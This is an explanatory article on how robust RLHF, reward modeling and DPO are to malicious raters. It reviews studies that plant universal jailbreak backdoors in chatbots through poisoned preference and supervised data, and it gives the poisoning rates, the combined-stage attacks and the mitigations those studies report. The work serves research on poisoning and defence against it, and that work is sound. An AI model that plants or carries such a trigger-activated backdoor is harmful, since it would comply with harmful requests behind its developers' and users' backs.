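# What Fraction of Malicious Raters Can Preference Learning and Reward Modeling Tolerate?

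## How raters train a model, and what a tolerable fraction means

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. Chatbot developers use it late in training, when a language model already writes fluently but doesn't reliably do what users ask. The people who judge are called raters. Some are hired contractors, and others are users who vote answers up or down. A malicious rater gives judgments meant to make the model worse or to serve a private goal, and may work with others. Developers often know little about their raters, so it matters what fraction can be malicious before the model goes wrong. That fraction depends first on how a judgment changes the model.

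### From comparisons to a tuned model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. They trained a network to predict those choices, then used its predictions as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system tries things and learns from the scores it gets. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 with a team of about 40 contractors. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model, so the opinions of a few dozen people can have a large effect.

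Its raw material is the comparison: one record of a prompt $x$, two answers, and the answer the rater preferred. Call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other one $y_l$. Developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score $r(x,y)$ meant to predict human preference. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

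$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives the odds of a win. Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1.1 means about 75%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

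$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

averaged over all comparisons. The formula has no term for who the rater was. A false record counts as much as a true one.

If many raters judge the same two answers and a share $q$ of them prefers the first, the loss is smallest when the score gap equals $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so the reward model in effect counts votes. Real datasets rarely contain many votes on one pair. Rando and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that in Anthropic's public preference dataset, each prompt had a single rater, who chose it and ranked its two answers. With such data, the reward model combines votes across similar prompts, and how it generalizes determines which prompts count as similar.

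The second stage tunes the language model to earn high scores. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability in the model from which tuning starts. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second penalizes drift from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training can push the language model toward strange answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. Classic RLHF maximizes this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

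*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the objective's exact solution, $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a 75-to-25 vote for answer A over answer B multiplies the odds of A by about 59,000, while a 45-to-55 vote divides them by about seven. PPO only approximates this solution, but it also magnifies whatever ranking the reward model has learned, so an attacker who can tip a vote slightly past 50% has more than a slight effect.

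Rafailov and colleagues then turned the solution around, writing the reward in terms of the tuned model, and substituted it into the Bradley–Terry loss. The result is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the language model on comparisons with no separate reward model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

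Here $h(y)$ measures how much likelier the tuned model is than the starting model to give answer $y$, on a logarithmic scale.

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and the step is larger the more wrongly the current model orders the two. The reward model's loss has the same property. This helps a poisoner somewhat, because a false record about a clear-cut pair contradicts what the model has learned and so has nearly its maximum effect, while honest records that the model already fits have hardly any. DPO also omits the second stage of RLHF, where an attack can fail. In that stage the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so a malicious rater can neither choose those answers nor label them directly, as Rando and Tramèr note.

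### Careless raters

Many wrong comparisons come from raters who mean no harm. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes mistakes due to limited time, attention or care from deliberate poisoning by a rater. Developers often pay by the item, which rewards haste. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes from the start by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

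Suppose honest raters prefer A to B with probability $p$, where $p$ is above one half, and a share $e$ of the raters choose at random with equal probability. A's share of the votes is then $(1-e)p + e/2$, which stays above one half for any $e$ short of 1. Now suppose instead that a share $e$ of the comparisons, picked at random, have their labels flipped, so the record shows the answer the rater rejected as the preferred one. A's share becomes $(1-e)p + e(1-p)$, which stays above one half as long as $e$ is below one half. Within these limits, both kinds of error shrink the score gap between A and B but don't reverse it.

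Experiments with random errors show much the same pattern. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that the accuracy of reward models was largely unaffected until 30 to 40% of the comparisons were flipped, though the models' confidence in their choices fell toward 50%. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly flipping 10% of comparisons lowered a reward model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy fell to chance only at 50% flips. The average score gap was more sensitive, halving at about 16% flips in the smaller of two models and 33% in the larger. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced real labels with random ones, which is closer to coin tossing. The reward model scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half random, and 0.532 with all random. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language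 Models* (2024) measured the tuned language model and reported that ten more points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by twenty to thirty points when it was above 40%.

These curves measure the effect of random errors, which point in all directions and mostly cancel, so they don't show that training can tolerate 30% or so malicious raters. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that depended on the length of the answers, in a language model trained with DPO. At 10% of comparisons, random flips lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.3%, while length-dependent flips lowered it to 51.7%, close to chance. Accuracy with length-dependent flips was 54.3% at both 20% and 30%, higher than at 10%, so the exact number should not be given much weight, but the gap is large. *Impact of Preference Noise*, however, found that three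 types of noise did similar harm at equal rates. The results probably differ because the two papers tested different kinds of error. A person who wants something from the model will make errors that share a direction and therefore do not cancel.

### What an attacker wants and is able to do

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. Flipping labels can do this, but it may take a large percentage of the data, and the developer will usually notice because standard performance measures drop. Other attackers want the model to go wrong only on a small set of inputs. A backdoor is a special case in which the bad behavior appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Attackers can also poison preference data for commercial reasons. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang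 and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who want to promote or demote particular outcomes in recommendation systems and chatbots.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, distinguish label flips, which change only the preference labels in the existing dataset, from injection, which adds new comparisons the attacker creates. A rater who only chooses between answers the developer supplies can at most flip labels, while one who also writes the prompts can do much of what injection allows. Casper and colleagues raise this worry about Anthropic's early data collection, in which raters talked with the model about any subject they liked.

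Getting into the rater pool does not look very hard. Wu and colleagues list fake accounts, malware on a user's device, signing up on a crowdwork platform, and bribing its existing workers. Each route has a cost, which they model as a limit on how many preference labels the attacker can flip. They also explain that screening is difficult because a preference has no correct answer to check it against, and a poisoned comparison can look like an unusual taste.

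### Three denominators

A poisoning rate is the share of a stated dataset that the attacker controls, but people often leave out which dataset they mean. In a team of 40 contractors, one malicious member is 2.5% of the raters. If that person works four times as fast as everyone else, they supply 4 of every 43 comparisons, or 9.3%. If the developer sends all questions about medicines to four contractors who share the work equally, and one of them is malicious, the attacker controls 25% of the comparisons on that topic.

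Studies use all three kinds of percentage. The noise experiments above measure the percentage of comparisons. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a study of how to combine human judgments when evaluating AI systems, uses the percentage of raters and tests up to 40% adversarial raters. At 40%, the error of a plain majority vote rose sharply. Dawid–Skene, a method that estimates each rater's reliability, had the lowest error, and every method still ranked the AI systems in nearly the right order. We can infer little from either result about a reward model trained with one rater per comparison, because there is no second judgment of the same item to help identify unreliable raters.

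Even the share of comparisons can be a misleading measure of a rater's influence. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers per prompt, producing 6 to 36 comparisons, and divided the loss for each prompt by that number. A rater who dishonestly ranks nine answers therefore adds six times as many false comparisons as one who ranks four, but no more weight in training.

### When a majority falls

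Now let a share $e$ of the raters always pick B, whatever they think of it, with everyone doing the same amount of work. A's votes come only from honest raters, so A's share is $(1-e)p$. It drops to one half when

$$e = 1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

If honest raters are unanimous ($p=1$), malicious raters must make up half of the pool to overturn them. At $p=0.75$ they need a third, and at $p=0.6$ one sixth. These thresholds assume that malicious raters vote for B every time, which is their best strategy. If they instead reported the opposite of an honest opinion, some of those votes would go to A on a contested question, and they would again need half of the pool.

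The tolerable fraction also depends on what the attacker can do, even when the goal is fixed. An attacker who can read the finished records and choose which to flip will flip only votes for A, bringing A down to a tie with B once the flips reach $p-\frac12$ of the comparisons. An attacker who can only add new votes for B must add $2p-1$ times the number of honest comparisons to reach the same tie.

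| Honest support for A ($p$) | Raters who always pick B, as a share of all raters | Chosen flips, as a share of existing comparisons | Injected comparisons, relative to the honest ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 17% | 10% | 20% |

The first and last columns describe the same attack with different denominators. For example, 50 votes injected into a dataset of 100 honest ones are half the original total but a third of the enlarged one. The last column also shows why a bigger dataset protects against a fixed number of injected comparisons but not against a fixed share. Yang and colleagues cite a similar theorem for offline RLHF, in which the number of injected comparisons needed to mislead training grows linearly with the size of the original dataset.

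An average agreement rate between raters is not enough to determine the threshold. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two raters agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so if every comparison were equally contentious, $p$ would be about 0.84 and the threshold about 40% of raters. But the same average can come from a mixture of pairs on which everybody agrees and pairs that are close to a coin toss, and a few percent of the raters would be enough to reverse the majority on the close pairs.

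Statisticians call this kind of threshold a method's breakdown point, the smallest corrupted share of the data at which the method's error can no longer be bounded. An average has a breakdown point of zero, because one extreme entry can shift it by any amount. A median has a breakdown point of one half. No method can do better using the data alone, because past one half the false entries could pass for the true ones. Theorems about rater pools have the same upper limit.

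This notion needs adjusting for preferences, because the most wrong a ranking can be is fully reversed, and a reward model with bounded error can still put every contested pair in the wrong order. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the smallest corrupted share that moves a consensus ranking by a chosen distance. That share is large when nearly all voters give the same ranking, but when voters are almost indifferent, a small change can reverse the consensus. In one of the paper's examples, with four items, corrupting less than 5% of the distribution was enough to reverse more than half of the pairs. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) relates the same quantity to the margin of victory in an election, which is $2p-1$ in the toy example.

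### Concentration

So far the malicious votes have been spread evenly over the data, but an attacker who cares about one topic has no reason to spread them. If 2,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern that topic, flipping 1,000 of them alters only 1% of the dataset but half of the topic's comparisons. That is enough to turn even a unanimous preference into a tie. If honest raters favor A only 75 to 25 on this topic, a tie takes 500 flips, or 0.5% of the dataset. At 60 to 40, it takes 200, or 0.2%.

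The developer may well not notice. Even if the reward model got every pair on the topic backwards, its accuracy on a test set with the same mix of topics would fall by at most two percentage points. That is not far from the 0.9-point drop that *Aligning to Illusions* reports from random flips in a tenth of the data.

The calculation assumes that the topic is isolated from the rest of the data, but in a neural network, training on one topic affects others. Honest comparisons on neighboring subjects might correct the scores, or the damage might spread to those subjects and become visible. How much this happens has to be measured, and some evidence comes from classifiers, which sort inputs into categories instead of comparing answers. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) added 126 poisoned examples to the training data of an image classifier and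 got a 74% error rate on one group of images, while accuracy on everything else stayed similar to the clean model's. In a face recognition dataset, 29 examples raised the error on one subgroup by 50%. They also proved that models which decide by local resemblance, such as nearest-neighbor methods, are inherently vulnerable to such attacks. According to NIST's summary of this work, the attacker needs a small number of poisoned examples, proportional to the size of the group under attack, so the number does not depend on the size of the whole dataset.

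A secret trigger is the extreme case of concentration. Honest raters do not know the trigger and never write it, so the attacker controls 100% of the comparisons that contain it. There is no honest majority to overturn, and the formula in $p$ does not apply. The model may still be protected if the triggered examples are too few for it to learn the exception, since the ordinary comparisons on similar prompts favor the opposite behavior. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model on prompts with the trigger, but carrying the behavior through to the tuned model took about 5%. They mention that one person could write the prompt and another rank the answers, which would bring honest votes back to the triggered prompts even with the same number of malicious raters in the pool.

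The tolerable fraction depends on the attacker's goal and powers. Malicious raters who make up 45% of the pool fail to overturn a judgment that 95% of honest raters share, but an attacker who picks the topic or writes the prompts may succeed with well under 1% of the comparisons.

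## A hidden trigger planted through a poisoned reward model

Honest raters never vote on prompts that contain a secret trigger, so the threshold for this attack has to come from experiments. *BadGPT* (2023), an early experiment, used film reviews as a stand-in for human preferences. With 10% of the data poisoned, a small reward model learned the trigger, and GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, learned it from the reward model. The attack success rate, meaning the share of test prompts on which the trained model did what the attacker wanted, was 98%. This shows that a backdoor can pass from a reward model into a language model, but a test of one poisoning rate on an easy task can't establish the minimum rate needed. Rando and Tramèr made the first full measurement later in 2023, trying six poisoning rates on a chatbot safety task and testing the reward model and the tuned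 language model separately.

### Simulating the attacker

The attacker wants a universal backdoor, a secret string that makes an otherwise safe chatbot comply with any harmful request containing it. The chatbot must still refuse harmful requests without the string, or the developer would notice. The attacker works as a rater, who can write prompts but not answers. They write harmful prompts that include the string, receive two answers to each from the model, and mark the more harmful answer as better.

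*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preference data from crowdworkers it hired to provoke its models into harmful answers. Anthropic spot-checked the workers' writing but did not filter workers by how well their judgments agreed with other people's. When its researchers later judged a sample, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The main harmlessness dataset from this project contains about 42,000 comparisons.

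Collecting new judgments would have been too expensive, so Rando and Tramèr altered this dataset. They added the trigger to the prompts of randomly chosen comparisons and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Their lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, came to 212 comparisons, and their highest, 10%, to 4,253. These percentages count only the harmlessness comparisons, not Anthropic's helpfulness data, which the experiment used at an earlier stage.

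The models were the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. Before RLHF, both went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples were the preferred answers from the comparisons, including the poisoned ones. Rando and Tramèr say in a footnote that they did this for simplicity and that the attack also works when the supervised examples are clean, but they give no figures for that case.

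### The reward model fails at half a percent

They tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out comparisons, once unchanged and once with the trigger added. Accuracy here is the percentage of pairs in which the model scores the harmless answer higher, so low accuracy on triggered prompts means the attack is working.

| Poisoning rate (share of harmlessness comparisons) | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, triggered prompts | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, triggered prompts |
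|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary prompts varies by only a point or so, which is about what chance would produce with 2,200 test pairs. A developer who checked accuracy in the usual way would see no sign of the attack, even with a tenth of the data poisoned.

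Poisoning 212 comparisons (0.5%) is enough to cut the 7B model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73.3% to 42.5%, a little worse than a coin toss. If the trigger reversed every judgment, accuracy would fall to 26.7%, the model's normal error rate. The drop at 0.5% is what we would expect if the trigger reversed about two thirds of the judgments. At 5% the reversal is almost complete, and the attacker gained little by poisoning more. Rando and Tramèr also found that the wrong score gaps grew with the poisoning rate, so the reward model became more confident in its reversed judgments as well as reversing more of them.

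The choice of which comparisons to poison made no consistent difference. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations, or only conversations about murder, did less damage than random selection at 0.5% (49.1% and 54.4% accuracy) and more at 3% (29.0% and 30.2%). Six other triggers, including a single token (a word or word fragment), worked about as well as the first. Model size had no clear effect either. The 13B model's accuracy fell further than the 7B model's at 3%, but the two ended up with similar accuracy.

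### The language model holds out until about 5%

In the second stage, the experimenters used PPO to tune language models of both sizes to score highly on the poisoned reward models. Each tuned model then answered 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. A reward model trained on clean data scored how harmful the answers were. The experimenters removed the trigger from the prompt before scoring so that only the answer could affect the score.

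The backdoor first appeared when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. At lower rates, the tuned models kept refusing even with the trigger present. Average scores on ordinary prompts stayed about the same at every poisoning rate.

The reward model's accuracy alone cannot explain this, because at 4% poisoning it had already fallen to 30.4%, close to the 28.2% at which the attack succeeded. Rando and Tramèr point to the reward model's growing confidence and to the number of prompts containing the trigger that are used in PPO. That number depends on what they call a crucial assumption, that the developer uses the same prompts for reward modeling and PPO. If the developer wrote new prompts for PPO, the trigger would never appear, and the language model would never be rewarded for obeying it.

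Even when a prompt contains the trigger, PPO can reward a harmful answer only if the language model writes one. Suppose, for illustration, that the model does so once in a hundred tries and PPO draws one answer per prompt. A single pass through the data would then produce about 2 harmful answers to triggered prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and about 21 at 5%. Each rewarded answer makes another more likely, so the behavior could plausibly die out at the lower rate but grow at the higher one.

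Two variations lowered the threshold to 3%. The first ran PPO for two passes, giving the language model more chances to find the rewarded answers. The resulting backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, even though two passes at 3% present more triggered prompts (about 2,550 against 2,130). Rando and Tramèr take this to mean that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen. Another possible reason is that the 3% reward model was less thoroughly reversed, at 38.2% accuracy, and a second PPO pass does not change the reward model.

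The second variation poisoned only comparisons about murder. Three percent of the whole dataset is about 1,280 comparisons, but that is a much larger share of those about murder, so the trigger appeared repeatedly in similar requests during the language model's training. This attack needed less poisoned data, and the backdoor worked well on murder but carried over to other harmful topics only to a limited extent.

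Both sizes of language model became vulnerable at 5%, so the somewhat larger model did not resist a given poisoned reward any better. The test was narrow, because the two models differ in size by less than a factor of two, started from supervised data with the same kind of poison, and learned from reward models of the same 7B size. The experiment does not explain why the larger model was no more resistant, and it did not test much smaller or much larger models.

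The backdoor emerged when 5% of the data was poisoned, but an attacker would need a higher rate to rely on it. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers in five LLaMA-2 models that the organizers had backdoored by the same method. The organizers poisoned 25% of the data to make sure that all five backdoors were strong, but the effect was still uneven. Adding the trigger lowered the average safety score from 2.8 to −12.1 in one model and from 3.3 to −5.1 in another.

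### Why a corrupted reward model may not corrupt the language model

Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already tolerates noisy labels from raters, who often disagree about which answer is more harmful. This explanation doesn't fit their results very well. The reward model, which learns from the noisy labels, failed at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The resistance appeared in the second stage, which uses no human labels.

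A better explanation starts from what the language model already does. Take one triggered prompt and sort the possible answers into refusals and compliant answers. Let $c$ be the probability that the model complies, and let the poisoned reward model score compliance higher than refusal by $\Delta$. Write $c=\sigma(\theta)$, so that training changes the single number $\theta$. Leaving the drift penalty aside, the expected reward is $c\Delta$ plus a constant, and reinforcement learning pushes $\theta$ upward with a force of

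$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,(c\,\Delta) = c\,(1-c)\,\Delta$$

The force is $\Delta/4$ if the model complies half the time, about 25 times weaker if it complies once in a hundred times, and about 250 times weaker if it complies once in a thousand. Even if the reward model is completely reversed, PPO will hardly change the policy, because nearly every sampled answer is a refusal and all the refusals score about the same.

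*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the expected PPO update for a prompt shrinks toward zero when the model's own answers to it earn similar rewards. Optimizers that rescale their steps don't fix this, because such prompts still contribute negligibly compared with the other prompts in the batch.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how this affects training time. They measured how widely the reward model's scores vary across the answers the starting model is likely to give. In the two-group example this variance is $c(1-c)\Delta^2$. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance's average over the training prompts. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore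 be slower than training with a very inaccurate one, and the same reward model can work with one starting model and fail with another. The proofs of these last two results assume a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every answer, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters gave consistent results.

The theory is about honest reward models, but it applies equally to poisoned ones. A reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts, which fell so fast in the 2023 experiment, measures how it ranks answers from a test set. Whether it can train the backdoor into a particular language model depends on how it scores that model's own answers. Yang and colleagues likewise note that false preferences affect the final model less directly and less predictably than false numerical rewards do.

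The penalty for drifting from the starting model also makes the attack harder. In the earlier example, with the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.1, a 75-to-25 vote multiplied the odds of an answer by about 59,000, enough to make a model that complied once in a thousand times comply almost always. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the multiplier is only about 39, and the same model would comply less than 4% of the time, even if PPO optimized perfectly. Whether a fixed amount of poison succeeds can therefore depend on $\beta$, which has nothing to do with the raters.

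*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to force a chosen behavior on the model. With the penalty in place, the bounds depend on the penalty's strength and on the distance between the target behavior and the starting model. But the paper assumes that the attacker knows the whole training setup and can construct a pair of answers with any desired difference between them, and that the learner always reaches the exact optimum. These assumptions leave out the difficulty of finding the rewarded answers, which is probably what stops a rater with a few hundred poisoned comparisons.

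### The 2026 retest

If the starting model matters this much, the poisoned supervised examples in the 2023 experiment may have contributed to the result. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the stages separately and in combination, using newer models (Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion).

Their supervised stage had 24,500 examples, 20,000 of them general instructions and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. To poison a refusal, they added the trigger to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. For the preference stage, they used the same Anthropic harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr and poisoned it in the same way. To measure success, they inspected answers to 250 held-out harmful requests and counted how many complied. A nonsensical answer counted as a failure for the attacker.

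The percentages for the two stages have different denominators. Two percent in the supervised stage means 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, which is less than 0.4% of all the supervised data. Five percent in the preference stage means 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100.

Poisoning 2% of the refusals produced an attack success rate above 90% after the supervised stage, but PPO with a clean reward model then reduced it to almost zero. Poisoning only the reward data also failed. At 5% of comparisons, the rate at which the backdoor had emerged in 2023, the tuned models hardly ever complied.

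Combining the two succeeded on the three larger models. On Llama-3, poisoning 5% of the comparisons and 0.5% of the refusals, about 23 examples, was enough to make the answers to triggered prompts clearly more harmful. More supervised poison made the answers even worse, including where the attack success rate was already high.

The two-group example would lead us to expect this. Poisoned supervised data makes the starting model comply when it sees the trigger, so a poisoned reward model has plenty of compliant answers to reward and only has to preserve existing behavior. A clean reward model gives those answers low scores, and training removes the behavior. Something similar can happen without malicious raters. According to *Alignment Tampering*, if the starting model's biased answers are also better written, honest raters will prefer them for their quality, and reinforcement learning can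 then amplify the bias.

The 1.7B model resisted the attack throughout. With 2% of the refusals and 10% of the comparisons poisoned, its answers to triggered and ordinary prompts remained nearly indistinguishable after PPO. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to a lack of capacity, although the experiment does not isolate which part of the training needs it. The earlier finding that size makes no difference between 7B and 13B does not extend to 1.7B, since the smaller model was safer in this experiment.

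The two studies still reach different conclusions about what 5% of the comparisons can do. The most likely reason is that the 2023 pipeline also used the harmful "preferred" answer from each false comparison as a supervised example. According to a footnote, the attack works without this, which counts against that explanation, but the footnote includes no figures. Other differences might also matter. The 2026 models had been trained on 4,500 explicit refusals, so they may have been less compliant before the attack. Their PPO stage used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the full model. The 2026 study also counted compliant answers, while the 2023 study compared harmfulness scores. Rerunning the 2023 experiment with clean supervised data and publishing the figures would resolve most of the disagreement.

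The studies also disagree about the supervised stage. Rando and Tramèr tested models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning alone, with 5% and 10% poison, and found no backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics. Sanderson and colleagues got success rates above 90% with 90 examples. The content of the poison may explain the difference. In the Anthropic data, a "harmful" answer is just the worse of two, and people often disagreed about which was worse, while the 2026 poison replaced a refusal with outright compliance. Sanderson and colleagues also drew their test requests from the same collection as their refusal examples, which makes generalizing easier.

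The combined attack also required the same trigger in both datasets. The 2026 study tested two independent attackers on Llama-3, each with a separate trigger. One poisoned 1% of the refusals and the other poisoned 3% of the comparisons. After PPO, the first trigger had no measurable effect and the second had almost none. The comparison is imperfect because 3% is below the 5% used elsewhere, but it suggests that the main danger is one attacker, or an organized group, with access to both datasets, and that independent attackers are unlikely to complete each other's attacks by accident.

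### The same comparisons under DPO

Under DPO, the language model doesn't have to come up with the harmful answer before training can reinforce it. The two-group example shows how much easier this makes the attack. If each group contains a single answer, the DPO loss on a poisoned comparison is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the value of $\theta$ in the starting model. At the start of training the upward push on $\theta$ is $\beta/2$, whatever the value of $c$. A model that complies once in a thousand times gets the same initial push as one that complies half the time. The rarer behavior still has further to go, but the first steps toward it are no longer almost zero.

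The results are consistent. Sanderson and colleagues report their most detailed DPO figures for the 1.7B model, which had withstood the attack under PPO when 10% of the reward data was poisoned. The table adds approximate counts, assuming the team trained on the whole harmlessness set of about 42,500 comparisons.

| Poisoned share of refusal examples | Poisoned share of comparisons | Records altered, approximately | Attack success rate after DPO |
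|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 180 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| None | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 850 | 100% |

The study treats the third and fourth rows as equal budgets of 1.5% and concludes that splitting the poison beats concentrating it. But the split attack's percentages can't be added, because it poisons 0.5% of 4,500 refusals and 1% of 42,500 comparisons. It uses about 30% fewer records than the concentrated attack, so it looks more efficient than the percentages suggest. The study also describes the second row as a larger total budget that achieves less, because 2% and 0.5% add up to 2.5%, yet that attack involves only about 300 records. Record counts are an imperfect measure too, because writing a harmful answer for the supervised data and flipping a preference are different jobs and might require access to different people.

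The gap between 92.8% and 100% is 18 of the 250 test requests, too few to support much on its own. The study also found that the split attack reached a high success rate earlier in training. The difference between the two training methods is larger and more reliable. Poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons gave the attacker nearly full control of a model trained with DPO, while poisoning 10%, with help from the supervised stage, achieved nothing on a model of the same size trained with PPO. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* also found DPO easier to poison than PPO.

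Nika and colleagues' theory seems to suggest the opposite: when the target behavior is far from the starting model, DPO under attack tends to stay closer to the starting model than RLHF does. But their result compares the exact solutions of the two training problems, and PPO may never get near its exact solution in practice, for the reasons above. The theorem and the experiments can therefore both be right.

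### A clean stage in between

Many developers use more than one kind of preference training, so Sanderson and colleagues tried a pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO, on Llama-3 and the 8B version of Qwen3. In every case they poisoned 5% of the reward model's comparisons.

When the supervised data was poisoned but the DPO stage was clean, the backdoor was largely gone before PPO began. DPO had taught the model to refuse triggered requests along with all the others, so the poisoned reward model had almost no compliant answers to reward. Nobody had to identify the trigger or remove any poisoned records. The same supervised and reward poison had worked on these models when PPO came directly after supervised training.

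The DPO stage can filter out the backdoor only if its own data is clean. When the DPO comparisons were poisoned and the supervised data was not, the backdoor survived into PPO and was still visible late in training. Spreading the poison over all three stages also produced a strong attack. The clean stage must also come between the source of the backdoor and the reward model that would preserve it. Without a poisoned reward model, an intermediate filter would add little, because clean PPO already suppressed the supervised backdoor by itself.

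### How robust RLHF is

Rando and Tramèr concluded that RLHF "might be inherently robust" to small amounts of poison and that the 5% their attack needed was probably impractical. They noted that their experiments assumed a developer who performed no quality checks and reused every prompt, both of which help the attacker. But they also noted that they used prompts and answers Anthropic had collected from its own models, and that an attacker who could experiment with the target model and choose prompts to suit it might need less than 5%.

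They also describe RLHF as brittle. Some of their tuned models answered harmful prompts with only an ellipsis, and others rambled. A steady average safety score on ordinary prompts doesn't rule out this damage, because an empty answer is harmless even though it is useless.

The retest strengthens the claim of robustness, but only against an attacker limited to the reward data. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons was no longer enough for that attacker, though the figures for reward data alone stop there, and a somewhat higher fraction may work. When the attacker also controlled a few dozen supervised examples, PPO gave little protection on models of 4 billion parameters or more. Much of RLHF's apparent robustness therefore seems to come from a starting model that refuses reliably, which PPO itself cannot guarantee. Testing each stage with all the others clean will miss the combined attack. In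 the 2026 experiments, the supervised poison and the reward poison each looked negligible when tested that way.

Removing the reward model would not prevent backdoors. Sanderson and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, as in mathematics, has no preference labels to poison. But in *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in this kind of training with about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the data.

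Whether 5% is impractical depends on how the developer divides the work among raters. In Anthropic's early data collection, Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. If the harmlessness comparisons were divided the same way, two such workers acting together could have supplied 8% of them. If the developer also reused the preferred answers as supervised examples, as Rando and Tramèr did, the same two people could have poisoned the supervised training stage too.

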